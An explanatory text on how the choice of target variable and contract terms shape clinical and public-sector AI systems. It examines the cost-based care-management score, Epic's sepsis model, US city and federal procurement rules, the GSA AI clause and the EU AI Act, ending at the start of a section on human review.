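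The tool's stated purpose was to predict complex health needs, but its target variable was total medical spending in the coming year. The researchers had the scores, the inputs, the target and later health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients from 2013 to 2015. Outsiders rarely learn this much about a commercial product.

They compared Black and White patients with the same score by counting the chronic illnesses active in the year the score was supposed to forecast. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 illnesses on average, 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Doctors might record illnesses differently for the two groups, so the researchers also checked test results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia, and higher cholesterol.

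To see how this affected enrollment, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the boundary were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation uses illnesses recorded during the year being forecast, so no hospital could have reached 46.5% by buying a better product. The simulation measures the size of the disparity, and a real model would remove only part of that disparity.

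### Why an accurate model missed the sickest patients

The tool treated Black and White patients almost equally as a forecast of spending. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. A hospital could have tested the product for racial bias using the vendor's own target and found almost none.

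Spending did not reliably reflect illness, because people who get less care have lower bills, however sick they are. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care that insurance does not remove, such as transportation, work and child care, and to discrimination and distrust between patients and doctors.

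Suppose each additional chronic illness adds $2,000 to a patient's annual costs. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than equally sick White patients, so a Black patient would need about 0.9 more illnesses (1,801 ÷ 2,000) to cost the same as a White patient. A perfect forecast of spending would give these two patients the same score. If *d* is the difference in spending between equally sick patients and *k* is the cost of one more illness, the gap in illness at equal scores is *d*/*k*. The formula doesn't include the model's accuracy, so a more accurate model would not close the gap.

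Cost was a conventional target. In *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost summarizes needs efficiently, appears in many datasets and requires no cleaning. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used tools, including this one, it ranked them by how accurately they predicted cost. A careful buyer who consulted that evaluation would have learned which product best met the vendors' objective.

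*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the tool would have passed a conventional validity test. That is probably true of a test on all patients together, since sicker people cost more on average. But comparing how ill patients in different groups are at the same score is also a simple test, and the hospital already had the records to do it.

### Changing only the target

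The best evidence that the choice of target caused the disparity is an experiment in which Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospitalizations), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

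| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models look reasonable on every performance measure, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles between the first and the last. A buyer who saw only the performance figures might have thought the choice of target was a minor technical detail.

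These programs are partly meant to save money, which is a serious reason to predict cost. The patients in the study were covered by risk-based contracts, which make a hospital bear some of the cost of their care. But the programs save money by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home, so a hospital that wants savings should care most about avoidable costs. On that measure, the model trained on chronic conditions did almost as well as the one trained on total cost (18.2% against 18.7%), and the model trained on avoidable costs did better than both.

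Even a model that predicts illness perfectly may not find the patients a program would help most. Obermeyer and colleagues note that hospitals assume the neediest patients benefit most. That assumption can fail as it did in the churn example, where the customers most likely to leave were the least likely to respond to an offer. Testing it would require comparing similar patients with and without the program.

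The doctors who reviewed the scores did little to correct them. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, which was not a statistically significant difference. If it had picked the patients predicted to have the most illnesses within each band of scores, the figure would have been 26.9%.

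After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the test on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in this data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the inputs and training process but replaced future cost with an index that combined cost and health. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Some improvement on this measure was likely because the new target included health. The test also used existing data, so it doesn't show that any patient received different care. The manufacturer could have discovered the problem earlier, since it already had the national data.

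### How Epic defined and dated sepsis

Epic Systems sells health record software that 56% of American hospitals and health systems used in 2021. In 2018, it released the Epic Sepsis Model as part of that software. Early treatment of sepsis can save a patient's life, but the condition is hard to recognize while it is developing. The model repeatedly scores each patient from 0 to 100, and staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold that the hospital chooses.

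Epic trained the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work.

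Both choices tied the target to what staff did. Billing practices differ between hospitals and departments, so the same illness may count as sepsis in one place and not in another. The definition of onset time matters even more for an early warning. Suppose a patient develops sepsis at 6 a.m. and a doctor orders antibiotics at noon. Epic's definition puts the onset at noon, so an alert at 11 a.m. looks like a prediction, although the patient has had sepsis for five hours.

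The model also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's order for them could raise the score of a patient the doctor already suspected of having sepsis.

### The evaluation at Michigan Medicine

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published an evaluation done at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. They used a definition of sepsis closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Sepsis under this definition occurred in 2,552 of about 38,500 hospitalizations, or 7%.

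Epic had reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. AUC measures how often a model scores a patient with the condition higher than one without it, so random scoring would give 0.5.

Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that, at the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalized patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would need to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one case.

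Tech Brew (2021) misread the model's AUC of 0.63 as accuracy when it reported that the model was correct only 63% of the time. At Michigan's threshold, the model classified about 80% of hospitalizations correctly, but a model that never raised an alert would have classified about 93% correctly. A buyer who asks for "accuracy" may receive any of these numbers.

Epic objected that the researchers had used a low threshold, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that doctors and nurses on ordinary duty would want a higher one. The company called the configuration hypothetical, but the hospital's operations committee had chosen the threshold of 6 for its own alerts, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would then find fewer than the 33% of cases it found at 6. The AUC would not change, because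 it covers every threshold.

Epic also argued that hospitals must tune the model before using it. This is a better objection, but it makes the reported AUC less useful to buyers, who cannot know how well the model will perform on their own patients until someone has tuned it. Epic denied that the model was secret, saying that customers could see its formula, inputs and accuracy figures, but a prospective customer would have needed to ask for them.

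Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The researchers criticized the model for identifying only 7% of sepsis patients whom clinicians missed. Since 183 is 7% of 2,552, both sides were apparently describing the same patients but drew opposite conclusions. The model flagged about 38 hospitalizations for each of these patients. Whether 183 early warnings justify nearly 7,000 flagged stays depends on how much staff time each alert takes and how much harm a delay causes, which neither side's figures include.

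Singh disagreed with Epic about the definition and timing of sepsis but did not accuse the company of a mistake in its calculations. Singh thought Epic's definition was not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

### Counting only predictions made before treatment

An alert is most useful before anyone suspects sepsis. The 2021 evaluation counted predictions until the patient met the definition of sepsis, but staff often act earlier. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the model on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician had recognized sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the definition.

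| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model at the same hospital could look excellent or useless depending on which predictions were included. Kamran and colleagues attribute the highest figure to label leakage, which happens when a model's inputs contain traces of the answer it is supposed to predict. In this case, the traces were the clinicians' orders.

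Predicting sepsis earlier is also harder, so leakage doesn't explain the whole decline. The researchers built a simple comparison model that did not rely on clinicians' orders. When they applied the same restriction to it, its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15. Much of the decline in Epic's model may therefore come from having less information early in a stay.

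The strictest test may be too strict, because a doctor can order a lactate test on only a vague suspicion, and an alert might still speed up treatment. Kamran and colleagues also ran a more generous test, which counted every prediction made before the first antibiotics or fluids, when a warning could still have brought treatment forward. The AUC was 0.55, only slightly better than chance.

These results come from one hospital system, and performance varied elsewhere. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis was more common, so the hospitals that most needed warnings tended to get less reliable ones.

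### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. According to company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic now recommended that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it, and was changing the model's definition of sepsis onset to a more commonly accepted one. The new target is Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that requires a suspected infection and worsening organ function.

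*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had tuned version 2 to their own patients. AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 and from 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. For predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, version 2's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

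This is a large improvement, but we can't tell how much of it came from the new target, because Epic also changed the type of model and the tuning at the same time. Obermeyer and colleagues changed only the target.

The four systems still had quite different results. The table uses the threshold at which the model found 60% of the sepsis cases in the study at each system.

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
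|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before clinicians acted | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A hospital that copied another system's threshold could get far more alerts than it expected, or miss many more cases. The last row also matters because the researchers, on Epic's advice, excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count, for whom the model is unreliable. At Michigan, finding 60% of the remaining cases means finding only about 42% of all sepsis cases (0.60 × 0.70). A buyer who wants to know how many patients the model will miss needs the figure for all cases.

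Version 2's target still depends partly on clinicians' decisions. Under Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, a suspected infection requires both a culture and antibiotics. A patient who did not receive both would not count as a case, so missing that patient would not lower the model's measured performance. Alerts may also have prompted some of the orders that later counted as evidence of sepsis. The researchers think this effect is unlikely to be large, since sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived.

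The new target may also put the onset too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centers, who read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. The survey probably overstates how early they would act on a busy ward, where nobody has picked out the relevant facts for them. But if they are even partly right, a model can predict Sepsis-3 onset two hours ahead and still warn staff after treatment should have begun.

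### False alarms and the unit of evaluation

Most evaluations judge a sepsis model once per hospital stay, using the patient's highest score, but nurses and doctors receive a series of alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared patient-level and prediction-level evaluation on 31,951 hospitalizations at Tufts Medicine in the Boston area. The hospitals ran version 2 silently, recording its scores without showing them to staff, and had not tuned it locally.

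When judged once per stay, version 2 had an AUC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for every true one at a threshold of 25. The researchers then checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

Hospitals often mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours after each alert, the AUC dropped to 0.53. An early false alarm can mute a later correct alert. The buyer's settings can therefore undo much of what the vendor's model achieves.

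The hourly results depend heavily on the method. Wong and colleagues also judged individual predictions and found an AUC of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. Local tuning could explain part of the difference, as could Tuttle and colleagues' method of calculating performance separately for each hour and then averaging it. Most sepsis at Tufts began within 12 hours of arrival, so giving higher scores early in a stay improves a model's result in a pooled test. Calculating performance by hour removes that advantage. Tuttle and colleagues also cite an evaluation in which a locally tuned version scored 0.89 per stay and 0.84 per prediction, so the gap between the two need not be large.

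In 2026, responding to a review of sepsis models, an Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that most of the studies covered first-generation models and cited the four-system evaluation as independent validation of the current model. That evaluation supports Epic on the model's ability to rank patients, but it also found many false alarms and large differences between hospitals. Its researchers advised each health system to test the model locally. None of these studies measured whether version 2 saves lives.

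Hospitals continued to use the first version after it was criticized. Epic reported that 95 organizations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2 by August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

### What a buyer could have asked for

A hospital could have learned a lot by asking each vendor which recorded event its model predicts. The answers would have been "total medical spending next year" and "a sepsis billing code, dated from the first intervention", and a doctor or nurse could have compared either with the hospital's goal without knowing statistics. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a suitable follow-up question about whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' health outcomes or needs. For the care management score, the buyer would also have needed to ask for which patients the target is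 a good proxy.

The buyer of an early-warning score needs to know when the vendor stops counting predictions and whether the inputs include orders from staff. If the vendor reports an AUC of 0.87, the buyer could then ask for the AUC on predictions made before the first sign of treatment. The vendor should also state which patients it excluded and whether the figure describes hospital stays or individual alerts.

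A local test comes after these questions because a test against the vendor's target can repeat the vendor's mistake. The hospital has to test the score against an outcome that reflects its own goal. For the care management score, that outcome was how sick patients with the same score were.

The test also needs enough patients. To estimate the share of sepsis cases that the model catches, accurate to about five percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 370 cases if the true share is 60% (1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.05²). At Tufts's sepsis rate of 3.3%, that means about 11,000 hospitalizations. Tufts Medicine would reach that number in four weeks, but a hospital with 40 hospitalizations a day would need nine months. A smaller hospital could pool its results with similar hospitals or run the model on old records, as long as the model is given only what staff had entered by each point in time.

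A buyer can make payment depend on such a test. This is harder when the tool comes bundled with record software the hospital already uses, as Epic's did, because there may be no separate purchase to refuse. The hospital can still leave the alerts off until it has run the model silently. Silent testing becomes difficult once staff rely on the alerts. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently side by side but could not, because the hospitals depended on them for patient care.

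## What public buyers write into AI contracts

Hospitals seldom publish their agreements with software vendors, but governments publish many of their purchasing rules, solicitations and standard clauses. Outsiders can therefore see what a public buyer asked for as well as what it got. These documents cover data rights, security and notice periods at length but contain much less about what a system should optimize. Public employees also often buy AI without negotiating a contract.

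### How seven American cities buy AI

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*. They found the cities through professional contacts, and large cities are overrepresented. Sixteen of the 19 people worked in technology or innovation departments, so the study is better evidence of how cities review vendors than of how a police or housing department decides what it wants. Five of the cities could not develop AI themselves, which leaves the vendor to choose what a system optimizes unless the city asks about it.

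A full purchase usually has six steps, though not every city follows all of them. A department states its needs in an RFP, vendors submit proposals, and a committee scores them. The city then picks a winner, negotiates a contract and oversees the work. Some city councils must also approve the contract.

One procurement specialist showed the researchers how scoring worked for an earlier technology purchase. Ten employees gave each proposal between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project team's qualifications and the project plan, then met to choose three vendors for a live demonstration. A vendor with an excellent team and a clear plan could score well on both while proposing to predict the wrong thing. A city could prevent this by also scoring how well the proposed target variable matches its goal.

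Many purchases never reach a scoring committee. Employees can buy inexpensive tools with a city purchasing card, use free services, accept donations or piggyback on another government's contract. Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most AI in these ways, though they base this on interviews rather than a count of purchases.

Cities set cost thresholds on the assumption that expensive purchases are riskier. That works reasonably well for school buses, but less well for AI tools, which can carry risk even when they cost little or nothing. One city's generative AI pilot cost $5, and in another city an employee used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information. Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing software for free. When an employee buys below the threshold, the city generally accepts the vendor's terms as written, and nobody drafts acceptance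 criteria because there is no payment to withhold.

In formal purchases, cities had to sign a contract before they could use a system that the vendor kept behind a paywall, and they often did not renegotiate afterward. Employees in several cities regretted the contract terms after a system caused harm. One city struggled to reach its vendor and then discovered that its contract allowed only five support calls.

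Vendors also withheld information, often by claiming it was proprietary. For example, they refused to provide accuracy figures for separate demographic groups. Even those figures can mislead if the vendor calculates them against its own target, as they would have for the care management score.

Other cities didn't know what to ask, or what to make of the answers. A team buying a chatbot never discussed the risk of wrong answers with the vendor. A privacy specialist whose department did ask for a performance statistic wondered, "How do we know if [what is reported] is good?" Another city bought a gunshot detection system whose vendor supplied neither performance results nor advice on measuring them, so employees had to devise their own metrics after the purchase, too late to use them to choose between vendors.

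Three of the cities had set up a separate AI review, which can also cover free and inexpensive tools. Its value depended on whether the reviewer could stop a purchase. When a vendor told one IT director that basic performance information was proprietary, the director refused to buy, because city policy made the review mandatory. Reviewers elsewhere lacked that power, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

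### Three documents for buying results

US federal agencies can use three documents to describe the result they want and let vendors propose how to achieve it, instead of listing deliverables in a statement of work. In the example below, a hypothetical benefits office wants to use a language model to answer claimants' questions.

| Document | What it contains | The benefits office's version |
|---|---|---|
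| Statement of objectives | The results the agency wants, in broad terms | Claimants get correct answers sooner |
| Performance work statement | Required results and measurable standards, which bidders may draft in response to the objectives | Answer routine questions within an hour, with serious errors in no more than 2% of answers |
| Quality assurance surveillance plan | How the agency will check the standards, and how often | Staff check 400 randomly chosen answers each month |

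If the office publishes only the first document, each bidder supplies the second, so the vendor writes the success metric. That can help an office that doesn't know what is feasible. But a bidder might define "answered" as "the claimant did not write again within a week", which also counts people who gave up.

The third document needs as much care as the second. Suppose the office fails the vendor in any month with more than 8 errors among the 400 answers. A vendor whose true error rate is exactly 2% would fail in about four months out of ten by chance, and one with a rate of 3% would pass in about one month out of seven. The plan should fix the sample size, define a serious error and allow for chance before any money depends on the result.

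Russell Vought directs the White House Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. In memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Vought (2025) strongly encourages agencies to buy this way. He argues that statements of work can impose unnecessary or overly limiting requirements, and that surveillance plans help when an agency can't define good metrics before it invites bids. Agencies that offer performance bonuses must consider whether the metrics are "correctly tied to desired business and mission outcomes". Vought is right to require this check, but he gives no method for doing it.

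### A solicitation with a quota

In 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave prospective vendors a statement of objectives for a program called the Extreme Vetting Initiative. ICE wanted software to automate its vetting of visa applicants and visitors, partly by searching social media and other public sources. It asked for a way to evaluate an applicant's probability of becoming a "positively contributing member of society", a criterion borrowed from an executive order. It also wanted at least 10,000 investigative leads a year.

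| | What ICE fixed | What it left to the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Language from the executive order | What a positive contribution is |
| Data | Public sources, including social media | Which facts about a person should matter |
| Objective | An automated judgment about each person | The target variable |
| Success metric | At least 10,000 leads a year | How to rank people so as to produce them |

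ICE specified quantities precisely but was vague about what its criteria meant. No dataset records who became a positively contributing member of society, so a vendor would have needed a proxy. In November 2017, 54 computer scientists and other experts made this objection in a letter to the Department of Homeland Security. They warned that developers might, for example, treat a Facebook post criticizing US foreign policy as a sign of a threat to national interests.

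The quota would have made matters worse because it acts as a decision threshold. Suppose 1,000 of the people screened in a year warrant investigation. Even software that ranked everyone perfectly would have to flag 9,000 others to meet the quota of 10,000. A vendor judged on the quota would have no reason to report that it had run out of people who warranted investigation.

ICE dropped the machine learning requirement in 2018 and turned to hiring people for the work. The critics could object in time because they had read the statement of objectives before ICE bought anything. Outsiders rarely get that chance with a private contract. We can't tell from this case what a vendor would have built, and a careful vendor might have negotiated a better definition.

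### What two White House memoranda require

M-25-22 applies to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency renews them. It excludes national security systems and common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that corrects grammar.

Its most useful rules concern testing. Agencies must test proposed systems before choosing one, "to the greatest extent practicable", and contracts must let them evaluate the system regularly after the award. The agency must run its independent evaluations on data that it has defined itself, that the vendor cannot access, and that resembles the data in actual use. Vendors must give the agency the access and time it needs for these evaluations.

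The cities that had to sign before seeing a system lacked this right. Hidden test data also prevents a vendor from tuning its product to the test. But the agency can still test against a poor target, such as spending instead of medical need.

Other provisions are weaker. Vought only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor releases it. Agencies should "consider" requiring vendors to notify them of new AI features. Several cities had already faced the problem of vendors adding AI to software under existing contracts.

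The second memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04; Vought, 2025), deals with the content of a model's answers. It explains how agencies must apply an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. The order lets agencies buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

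Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the developer built and tested the product (a model, system or data card), resources for users, and a channel for reporting outputs that violate the principles. An agency that wants more assurance can also ask for bias test results, the system-level prompts on how the model should handle incomplete or disputed information, and any changes a reseller has made. A reviewer who reads the system prompts can see part of what the model is told to optimize, which few of the other documents in this section would reveal.

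But the memorandum sets no test that a model must pass and no acceptable rate of false answers. A large developer could probably meet the minimum by sending documents it already publishes. A critique in Lawfare makes a similar point, that vendors may evaluate their own performance. Under the memorandum, agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before they use an option to extend one, so the critique's claim that the administration gives those contracts "a free pass" is somewhat overstated.

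Vought also tells agencies to make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so that they can terminate a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. A vendor can therefore lose money under a vague standard. Because it has to guess how an official will judge neutrality, it may make the model avoid a subject altogether, which would make the model less useful.

### The 2026 contract clause

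The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many federal agencies use, spent much of 2026 drafting a standard AI clause. The first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026), covered AI in general. After two rounds of public comment, GSA issued a final version for language models as a "class deviation", which makes it policy without formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on October 19, 2026, and stays in effect until GSA withdraws it or adopts it as a regulation.

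The contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritize accuracy and objectivity when answering factual questions. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. GSA mostly removed the term "unbiased AI principles", but contractors must still provide documents about those principles on request.

"Reasonable efforts" sets a standard for the vendor's conduct but not for the quality of the answers. Models with error rates of 2% and 12% could both comply if their developers tried equally hard. Leaving out a maximum error rate is defensible in a clause written for every kind of agency, because a rate acceptable for drafting press releases would be far too high for calculating benefits, but each agency then has to add its own maximum.

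The government may assess the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and may suspend its use at any time. Under the June draft, a suspension would have lasted until the vendor had satisfactorily addressed the performance problems, which at least implied a standard for returning to service. The final text has no such standard.

In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Vendors face the same uncertainty, and officials in different administrations could apply different tests to the same contract. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology also thinks the new wording leaves some room for political pressure, though less than the earlier drafts did.

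Contractors must also report, within seven days, a material change that makes the model's answers more biased, less truthful or otherwise worse. Identifying such a change requires knowing how the model performed before. An agency that ran the tests required by M-25-22 would have that baseline and could rerun the tests after each update. Without them, it would depend on the vendor to notice and admit the decline.

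The GSA's AI contract clause overrides conflicting vendor terms, including those a user accepts by clicking, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. The cities that accepted vendors' terms as written had no such protection.

| | Vendor discloses | Testing | Vendor promises | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | Its testing procedures, and details for assessing high-impact uses | By the agency, on data hidden from the vendor | Access for testing, and no training on nonpublic agency data without consent | In force |
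| M-26-04 | Four basic items, and more on request | None required | To follow the two principles | In force until December 11, 2027, unless extended |
| GSA clause | Material violations within 72 hours, harmful changes within seven days | Optional, by the government | Reasonable efforts toward accurate answers | In effect, with formal rulemaking still to come |

### Intended purpose in European law

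The European Union's AI Act instead bases many of a vendor's duties on a system's "intended purpose", which it defines as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The provider is usually the company that developed the system. The definition covers the context and conditions of use, as well as what the provider writes in instructions, technical documentation and sales materials.

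This stated purpose helps determine whether a system counts as high-risk, as many systems for hiring or for deciding on public benefits do. For a high-risk system, the purpose also sets the standard for other duties. The provider must assess the risks from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The system's data and accuracy must be appropriate for the purpose.

A provider that states a narrow purpose narrows its own duties. But if a vendor describes a score in its manual as a forecast of medical spending and promises in its brochure to find the patients who most need help, it could not easily rely on the manual alone, because the definition of purpose includes sales materials. A buyer should keep the brochure and quote the vendor's claims in the contract.

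The buyer can also change a system's purpose. Suppose a city licenses a writing assistant sold for drafting letters, and its personnel office starts using it to rank job applicants, perhaps without telling anyone in procurement. This turns a low-risk product into a high-risk one. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, notes that an organization that repurposes a system in this way takes on the provider's obligations.

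The European Commission also publishes voluntary model contractual clauses for public buyers, which experts updated in March 2025. One version is for high-risk systems and a lighter one is for others. The buyer and supplier describe the system's intended purpose in an annex, so the buyer's account of its goal can become part of the contract. The clauses turn many of the Act's requirements into promises that the buyer can enforce, and a buyer can use the lighter version where the Act requires little. By design, the clauses do not cover acceptance, payment, delivery dates or liability, so a buyer that adopts them still has to write the test a system must pass before the buyer pays for it.

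The EU has postponed the AI Act's main duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation moved the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. Rules for a further group of high-risk systems follow in August 2028. This fits the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), which puts the Act's full effect in 2028. The duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system already applies.

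The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the 2026 changes mostly cosmetic. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. Until December 2027, a public buyer that wants these protections for a hiring or benefits system generally has to get them by contract.

### Grading the goals

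Reviewers from outside the organization can also check a specification. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) introduces a process for them to follow. It has four parts: a chart of who is responsible for each stage of a project, interview questions for each group of people involved, a rubric for grading the work, and a template for the final report. The rubric covers every stage from the case for building the system to monitoring it in use, and grades whether the goals are measurable and ranked.

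Ranking matters because two measurable goals can conflict. Suppose a housing office wants to prevent homelessness and also to shorten the longest waits. One family has an 80% chance of losing its home within six months and applied in the spring. Another has a 20% chance and has waited four years. If the office has only one apartment and has not ranked its goals, whoever sets the weights in the software will decide which family gets it, and the same weights will apply to later cases.

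Kim and colleagues tried the process on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a tool that allocates housing assistance at a public agency, and found problems specific to each system. The six experts they interviewed were broadly favorable. But the researchers ran both trials themselves and did not try to show that better grades lead to better systems. A project could get the highest grade for having measurable, ranked goals even if those goals were bad.

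The rubric could be most useful before a purchase. If a buyer graded its own draft RFP and the goals scored low, it would need only to rewrite a few pages, whereas changing the goals of a running system is expensive.

### How much to specify

The Professional Services Council, an association of government contractors, told GSA that the agency's June draft imposed compliance burdens that could fall disproportionately on some firms, and asked for a phased introduction (PSC, 2026). Fixed compliance costs are a general worry for small vendors. If meeting a buyer's requirements costs $150,000 whatever the size of the contract, that is 1.5% of a $10 million contract and 30% of a $500,000 one. Small vendors will then bid less often, and the buyer will have fewer systems to choose from.

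A vague contract doesn't necessarily help small vendors. Employees in several cities struggled to turn off AI features that vendors had added to software the city already depended on, and the vendors in that position tend to be large. A test on the buyer's own data also helps a small company with a better product, because the company can show that its product works without relying on a famous name. Documentation is usually the expensive requirement, and a buyer can cut it for low-risk uses while keeping the test.

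Fixing the aims too early is a more serious danger. A city that writes "95% accurate" into an RFP before anyone has explored the data may attract only vendors willing to promise that figure. But the cities that signed loose contracts seldom got to tighten them. Phased payment, which MD Anderson could have used, helps with both problems if the contract specifies the test from the start and the buyer sets the required score after a short first phase.

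The complaint about paperwork has the most support. Existing documents can satisfy M-26-04's minimum, and city employees who did receive technical answers often could not judge them. The privacy specialist who asked whether a reported number was good needed a comparison, such as current employees' error rate on the same cases, rather than more forms.

Testing takes work, and small cities may have nobody to do it. They could share the work, as many already share contract language through the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments. One city's test results for a permit chatbot would be somewhat useful to another city with similar rules. A contract that forbids a city to disclose how a product performed would prevent this, so the right to disclose results may be more useful to a small city than several pages of technical requirements.

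No study discussed here compares similar purchases made under detailed and loose contracts, so the benefit of specifying more is plausible but unmeasured. Better contract language also would not cover a tool that an employee buys with a purchasing card. For those purchases, a city could ask the employee to write two sentences before anyone uses the tool on residents' cases, one on what they want it to do and one on how they will know if it gets something wrong.

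## How human review is specified: unemployment fraud and nursing-home care

A buyer that doubts a system's objective can limit the harm by having a person check the output before anyone acts on it. Two American cases show how this safeguard can fail. Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud without human review. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, left the final decision on nursing-home coverage to doctors, but a subsidiary gave the staff who prepared the cases a target for keeping stays close to a computer's prediction.

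### Fraud findings without a reviewer

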